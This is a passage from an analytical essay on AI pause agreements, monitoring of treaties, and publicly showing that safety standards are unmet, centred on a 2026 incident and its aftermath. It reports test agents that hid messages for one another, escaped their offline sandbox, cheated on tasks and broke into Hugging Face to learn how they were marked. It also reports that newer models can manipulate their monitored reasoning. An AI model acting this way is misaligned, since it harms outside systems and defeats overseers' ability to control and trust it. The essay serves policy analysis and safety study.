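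These results seem to count strongly against the ceding argument, since a country that pauses alone gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year agreement. But they depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes development, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop others from causing a catastrophe. Gan also reports what happens if each country remains dangerous until it has finished.

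| What the countries do | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both remain dangerous until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the last column, neither kind of pause makes the world safe, because the follower eventually builds the same systems with less safety knowledge. Sharing that knowledge helps more than pausing. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a lone pause falls from 94% to 47%.

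The only pause in the table is by an entire country, so these benefits are available to a government considering a national halt but not to a company stopping alone.

### Why an agreement has a clock

Each country in Gan's model prefers a mutual pause to a race, but would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses. Gan assigns illustrative values of 3.2 to cheating successfully, 2.5 to a mutual pause and 1.0 to a race. A country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because its rival resumes racing.

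Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of finding a secret project. But at this level of monitoring, an attempt to cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time, so the agreement depends on neither side trying.

Inspectors have to find a secret project before the cheating country catches up with the leader, and the longer a pause lasts, the less time they have to find a new one. Even if both countries stop training better models, they keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts in the second year runs on far more computing power than one that starts on the first day. It therefore catches up sooner, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

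If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and have w months, the chance that they find a secret project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires mw to be about 0.383, so halving the time doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs money, and with Gan's values either country would rather race than pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance, so the agreement can hold only while a country that cheats would need at least that long to catch up.

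| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The limit falls at month 18.9, but it changes considerably with the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The limit is month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart after a warning or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. A verified promise to do equal safety research extends it to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and more valuable to both sides.

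An inspection system that is fast enough on the first day can become too slow later, because projects that start later need less time to catch up. Suppose the countries agree to find any violation within a year. A project that begins at month 12 needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who find it after ten months are too late, even though they met the one-year target.

Export controls have mixed effects on an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could then hold at Gan's normal monitoring cost. Keeping chips from China would therefore make an agreement easier to verify. But a follower that expects to lose a race wants more from a deal. If the leader would have 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the limit drops from month 18.9 to month 10.8, because the follower gains less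 by cooperating.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he gives the outcomes, so the 18.9-month figure is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in his simulation a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

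The shortening depends less on these choices because it comes from the growth of computing power. If an agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the shortening in the model would stop. But developers would then restart with no more computing power than they had before. In Gan's earlier model, the extra computing power gained during an early pause made it useful even if nobody learned anything. For people who want a long halt to do safety research, losing that benefit is probably acceptable.

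### Halting everywhere until safety is shown

The strict standard leads most directly to a proposal for a worldwide halt until somebody shows how to build these systems safely. Häggström compares developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei's proposals would slow the car to 85, but the driver needs to stop. If everyone stops, no careless developer can take the lead, so the ceding argument counts against the proposal only if the halt won't happen or won't last.

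Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. A worldwide pause would remove only one of Amodei's objections, the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first. If he would still refuse, he should argue from AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely, because competition with China would no longer be a reason to oppose a pause.

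Gan describes a more detailed proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited ones. The five-year pause is much longer than the agreement in Gan's main example can last, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on chips.

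Such an agreement depends on the leader's threat to restart the race if the follower cheats, and very high stakes make that threat harder to believe. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his simulation, a race from the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. A government that shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions, because nobody would believe it was willing to race.

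A halt "until safety is shown" also has no end date, and in Gan's model an end date helps. If the leader will restart in six months anyway, a follower that needs eight months to catch up gains little by cheating. The countries could get some of the same protection by agreeing to short terms and renewing them only after a full inspection, so that neither would ever have to trust its rival for longer than the rival needed to overtake it. With the catch-up times in the table, the first term could last nearly 12 months, but a term starting one year later would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and one starting after two years shorter than 5.7 months. Gan doesn't model renewals, and each one would give a government that had lost patience a chance to leave.

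## Showing publicly that the standard is not met

Until an agreement or law binds everyone, a developer can at least measure its systems against the strict standard and publish how far short they fall. Developers can use a standard this way even if nobody meets it, whereas the ceding argument assumes that failing the standard means stopping. Measuring gives rivals hardly any advantage, and the published result might make them more careful whether or not the developer stops.

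### How a finding could make rivals safer

A rival that thinks its own models are harmless has no reason to slow down. It might change its mind if it learned that a similar model, trained in a similar way, had got out of control. Anthropic, for instance, searched its old test logs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In September Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to them.

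Showing publicly that the standard is not met only works if rivals believe that the cause of the failure applies to them too. If they decide that the leader was just sloppy, they may conclude that the world would be safer if they led. The finding can also backfire, because a report that AI agents broke into another company shows how capable those agents are. A rival could read it and decide that it has fallen behind.

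Staff and customers can use a public finding that a company doesn't meet the standard as grounds to object. In 2024, employees of AI companies asked for the right to criticise their employers, complaining that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. TIME reported that their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, called employees "an important line of safety defense". An employee who cites a published test that the company failed doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. A customer can ask about the same test before signing a contract.

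A finding also gives governments grounds to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California cited the summer's incidents as a "warning shot". They asked the companies to set up at once a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could check. They asked the companies because they expected AI to move faster than governments could. But competition law would be an obstacle to negotiating such a framework, so the companies would probably need the government's help anyway.

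Any reduction in rivals' risk through these routes counts towards s in the break-even formula.

### What a useful demonstration contains

A developer should publish the requirement before running the test, because otherwise it could choose one that it nearly meets after seeing the results. It should then describe the test, including which model it tested, which safeguards were on and how many runs it did. It should include the failures in the result and have somebody outside the company check it.

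A public statement that a standard is not met can easily omit the size of the shortfall. Suppose the standard requires that an agent leave its test environment without permission in fewer than one run in 100,000. A developer that sees no escapes in 3,000 runs has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, since the upper bound after n clean runs is about 3/n. That bound is 100 times the required rate, and the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that the agent meets the standard.

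If a second developer sees 30 escapes in 3,000 runs, its rate is about one in 100, which misses the requirement by a factor of 1,000. Even that rate is a minimum, since the runs cover only situations the testers thought of. The first developer also missed the standard, but only because it failed to show that its system is safe. The second has shown that its system is unsafe, which gives rivals and regulators much more reason to react.

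The outside check should establish what went wrong and why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they colluded. They should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to get the basic facts out sooner.

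### The Hugging Face incident

The most influential demonstration of 2026 was an accident. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, on 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on the hardest tasks then found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. They broke into other companies' systems, chiefly Hugging Face's, to look for answers and to find out how the test was marked. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly thought the automatic marker would reject it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some agents read the messages, decided that the others were behaving unethically, and refused to join in.

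OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the messages, and agents getting online without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

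Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the company identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

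OpenAI missed a fairly ordinary requirement, that a test shouldn't break into another company. You can agree with that without having a view on whether anyone can control superintelligence, which made the incident persuasive to people who had never taken the strict standard seriously.

It is less clear whether the incident shows that the strict standard is unattainable, because OpenAI had left precautions switched off. In later tests, the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The company also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If so, better management could have prevented the incident, as Amodei's view of AI risk would suggest. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors it used in its investigation, and a known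 attack is easier to catch than a new one.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

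Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. Their investigation is a good check on how the agents behaved and why.

The investigation is hardly a check on OpenAI. By agreement, it did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or how good the planned fixes were. The investigators saw almost nothing from outside that week, although agents had been using similar message boards since May. The claims about the hundredfold reduction and the day's warning therefore still rest on OpenAI's word.

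A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the forum copy of the report, thought OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the sort of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, and a law to compel it if companies wouldn't volunteer. That seems fair, though letting three outsiders read the agents' private reasoning still provided far more access than the public usually gets.

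OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last one we get.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) highlighted that senior people from such fierce competitors had signed together.

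The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Andrew Trask's count that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The percentages use LinkedIn staff numbers, which include non-research staff, so they probably understate support among researchers.

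The letter contains no test or measurement, so it isn't a demonstration in the sense above. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before the letter, a worried researcher at OpenAI might have assumed that people at Google weren't worried. The letter made that assumption hard to maintain. A company that thinks its rivals are worried too has less reason to expect them to race regardless of what it does.

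Nate Soares thought the letter's wording was too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying everything, somebody would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter played down the danger but defended the compromise because fewer people would have signed a stronger version. He is probably right if the aim was to create common knowledge, but Soares's version would have been more useful as a statement of how far short the systems fall.

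### September

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is narrower than saying that nobody should build such systems, but it is a remarkable concession from someone in his position. He called for safety bars that every developer would have to meet.

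OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning its models write out before they act. Pachocki reports that this works less and less well, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had said this kind of monitoring would have caught the July attack.

Two days after his essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports him saying that people at Anthropic feel obliged to build the technology themselves, dangerous or not, because they don't trust anybody else to be careful. Coxon thought this reasoning, which is the ceding argument, was hubris.

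Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about how worried people were. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So within three days a senior person at each of the two leading companies had said publicly that the standard was not met.

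Despite his criticism, Coxon had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to beat a competitor, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports. He worried that a company under growing pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how dangerous ones might go wrong. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast, so it is best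 read as an informed worry.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

### What changed and what did not

The incident changed OpenAI's practices most directly. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test, the company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, which it says brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

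During its training delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Meanwhile, new models kept coming out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing its account of the incident and three days before its chief scientist's warning. GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that he had not yet reviewed two of them properly because he had so much else to cover that month. Pachocki also confirmed in his essay that OpenAI was still directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

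Government policy changed less than the companies' public statements did. An accord and several bills followed, but President Trump refused to slow AI development. Berkowitz found nobody in China who had changed their mind in the same way.

No public measure of the shortfall exists yet. In November OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models, which Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest. An ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these scores must be on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. They measure only capability, and without a matching measure of how well people can monitor the models, nobody can say whether the shortfall is growing or shrinking.

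The order of these events, starting with the July incident, doesn't prove that each caused the next. The employees' letter doesn't mention the incident and is mostly about automated research. Amodei lists the speed of AI progress before the attack among his reasons, and said that no safety incident had caused the November delay. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds other influences, including an Anthropic report on attempts to misuse Claude for research that could aid bioweapons. Berkowitz points to the coming midterm elections and suggests that a public show of caution may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

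The evidence that the incident caused later changes is strongest where someone cited it as the reason for a specific action, as OpenAI did for its monitoring rules, and weakest for the broad change in what chief executives were saying. Because the incident was an accident with a victim, we can infer little from it about how people would react if a developer calmly published a failed safety test.

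### Whether the developer has to be at the frontier

Developers sometimes argue that they need to stay at the frontier to show the world what is wrong with frontier systems. Pachocki makes the best case for this. He observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For instance, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing. Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

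The July incident partly supports them. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards did most of the damage, and no outside evaluator could have tested it without OpenAI's permission. Findings also go out of date, so a developer that stopped would soon be describing old models. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone who could test only Sol would be unable to check that claim.

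But outsiders produced much of the evidence in 2026. Hugging Face exposed the attack before OpenAI knew about it, and three visitors established how the agents had behaved. The British government's testers, who don't build frontier models, bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards and caught agents acting without permission in a cybersecurity exercise the testers ran. Outsiders also have less reason to explain away what they find. OpenAI's own staff had noticed signs of trouble in May, but the company carried on.

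The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Showing that a system fails requires access to it, while learning to prevent the failure may require repeated training at the frontier. Pachocki's argument is much stronger for prevention, so a developer that says it must lead in order to warn the public is making the weaker version of the case.

A developer has to build a system before anyone can test it, but that developer need not be a careful one. If Anthropic stopped building frontier systems, METR could still investigate OpenAI, provided OpenAI gave it access. A very careless developer might refuse, so outside evaluators can replace a careful developer in this role only if governments give them a right of access.

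### Whether only a costly stop is believed

The other dispute is about what rivals learn when a developer admits a shortfall and carries on. They learn little from an admission that an insincere developer could make just as easily, and more from one that would hurt an insincere developer to make. TIME reported that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing did them little harm, and all three companies kept building AI.

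Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value. Because resigning cost him his shares, it is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, applied the same test to the companies when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks opposes slowing down, but Soares, who supports it, would make a similar demand. If engineers announced that their bridge might collapse but kept it open to traffic, drivers would reasonably assume that it was safe.

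This example uses invented numbers to show how bad the problem could be. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader has found a serious danger. A leader that has found one publishes a warning 90% of the time, and a leader that hasn't still publishes a warning 60% of the time, to influence regulation or impress investors. The warning therefore raises the rival's estimate only to 39%. The rival then sees whether the leader stops. A leader that has found nothing serious stops only 2% of the time, and the table shows the rival's final estimate.

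| What the leader does after its warning | If half of the leaders that found a danger would stop | If one in ten would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 94% | 76% |
| Goes on | 25% | 37% |

In the middle column, when a leader warns but carries on, its rival ends up less worried than it was at the start. This is the danger Sacks and Soares have in mind. If this is what happened, the September statements did harm.

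The ceding argument gives even a frightened developer a reason to continue, and rivals know this because they use the argument themselves. They therefore learn little about how worried the leader is from seeing it continue, so its warning still has some effect. The more widely people accept the ceding argument, the less damage a developer does by admitting that it falls short of the standard and continuing anyway.

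Defenders of admission can also say that it exposes the developer to harm. When OpenAI identified its own models, it connected itself to an attack that the victim had already reported to law enforcement. AI stocks fell after the September statements, according to Martin. And if every admission obliged a developer to stop, its staff would be under pressure to find nothing wrong, the same pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

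Whether statements that are easy to make can work also depends on the kind of race the companies are in. Martin and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both call it a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so talk would not help. But in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company would rather pace if it expected its rival to, so even an easily made public statement can shift expectations enough to matter. Such a statement still can't be trusted entirely, because a company gains when its rival slows down and so has a reason to promise restraint it doesn't intend to show.

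On balance, the sceptics are right that rivals should discount words, but wrong to treat a full stop as the only alternative. A developer can publicly accept a smaller setback, as OpenAI did with its August pause and Anthropic did by delaying training. Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. The signal would be much stronger if Anthropic published what it had to achieve before restarting. If it restarts on schedule without doing so, its rivals will have learned that it could tolerate a six-week delay, but not much about whether it is any closer to meeting the standard.
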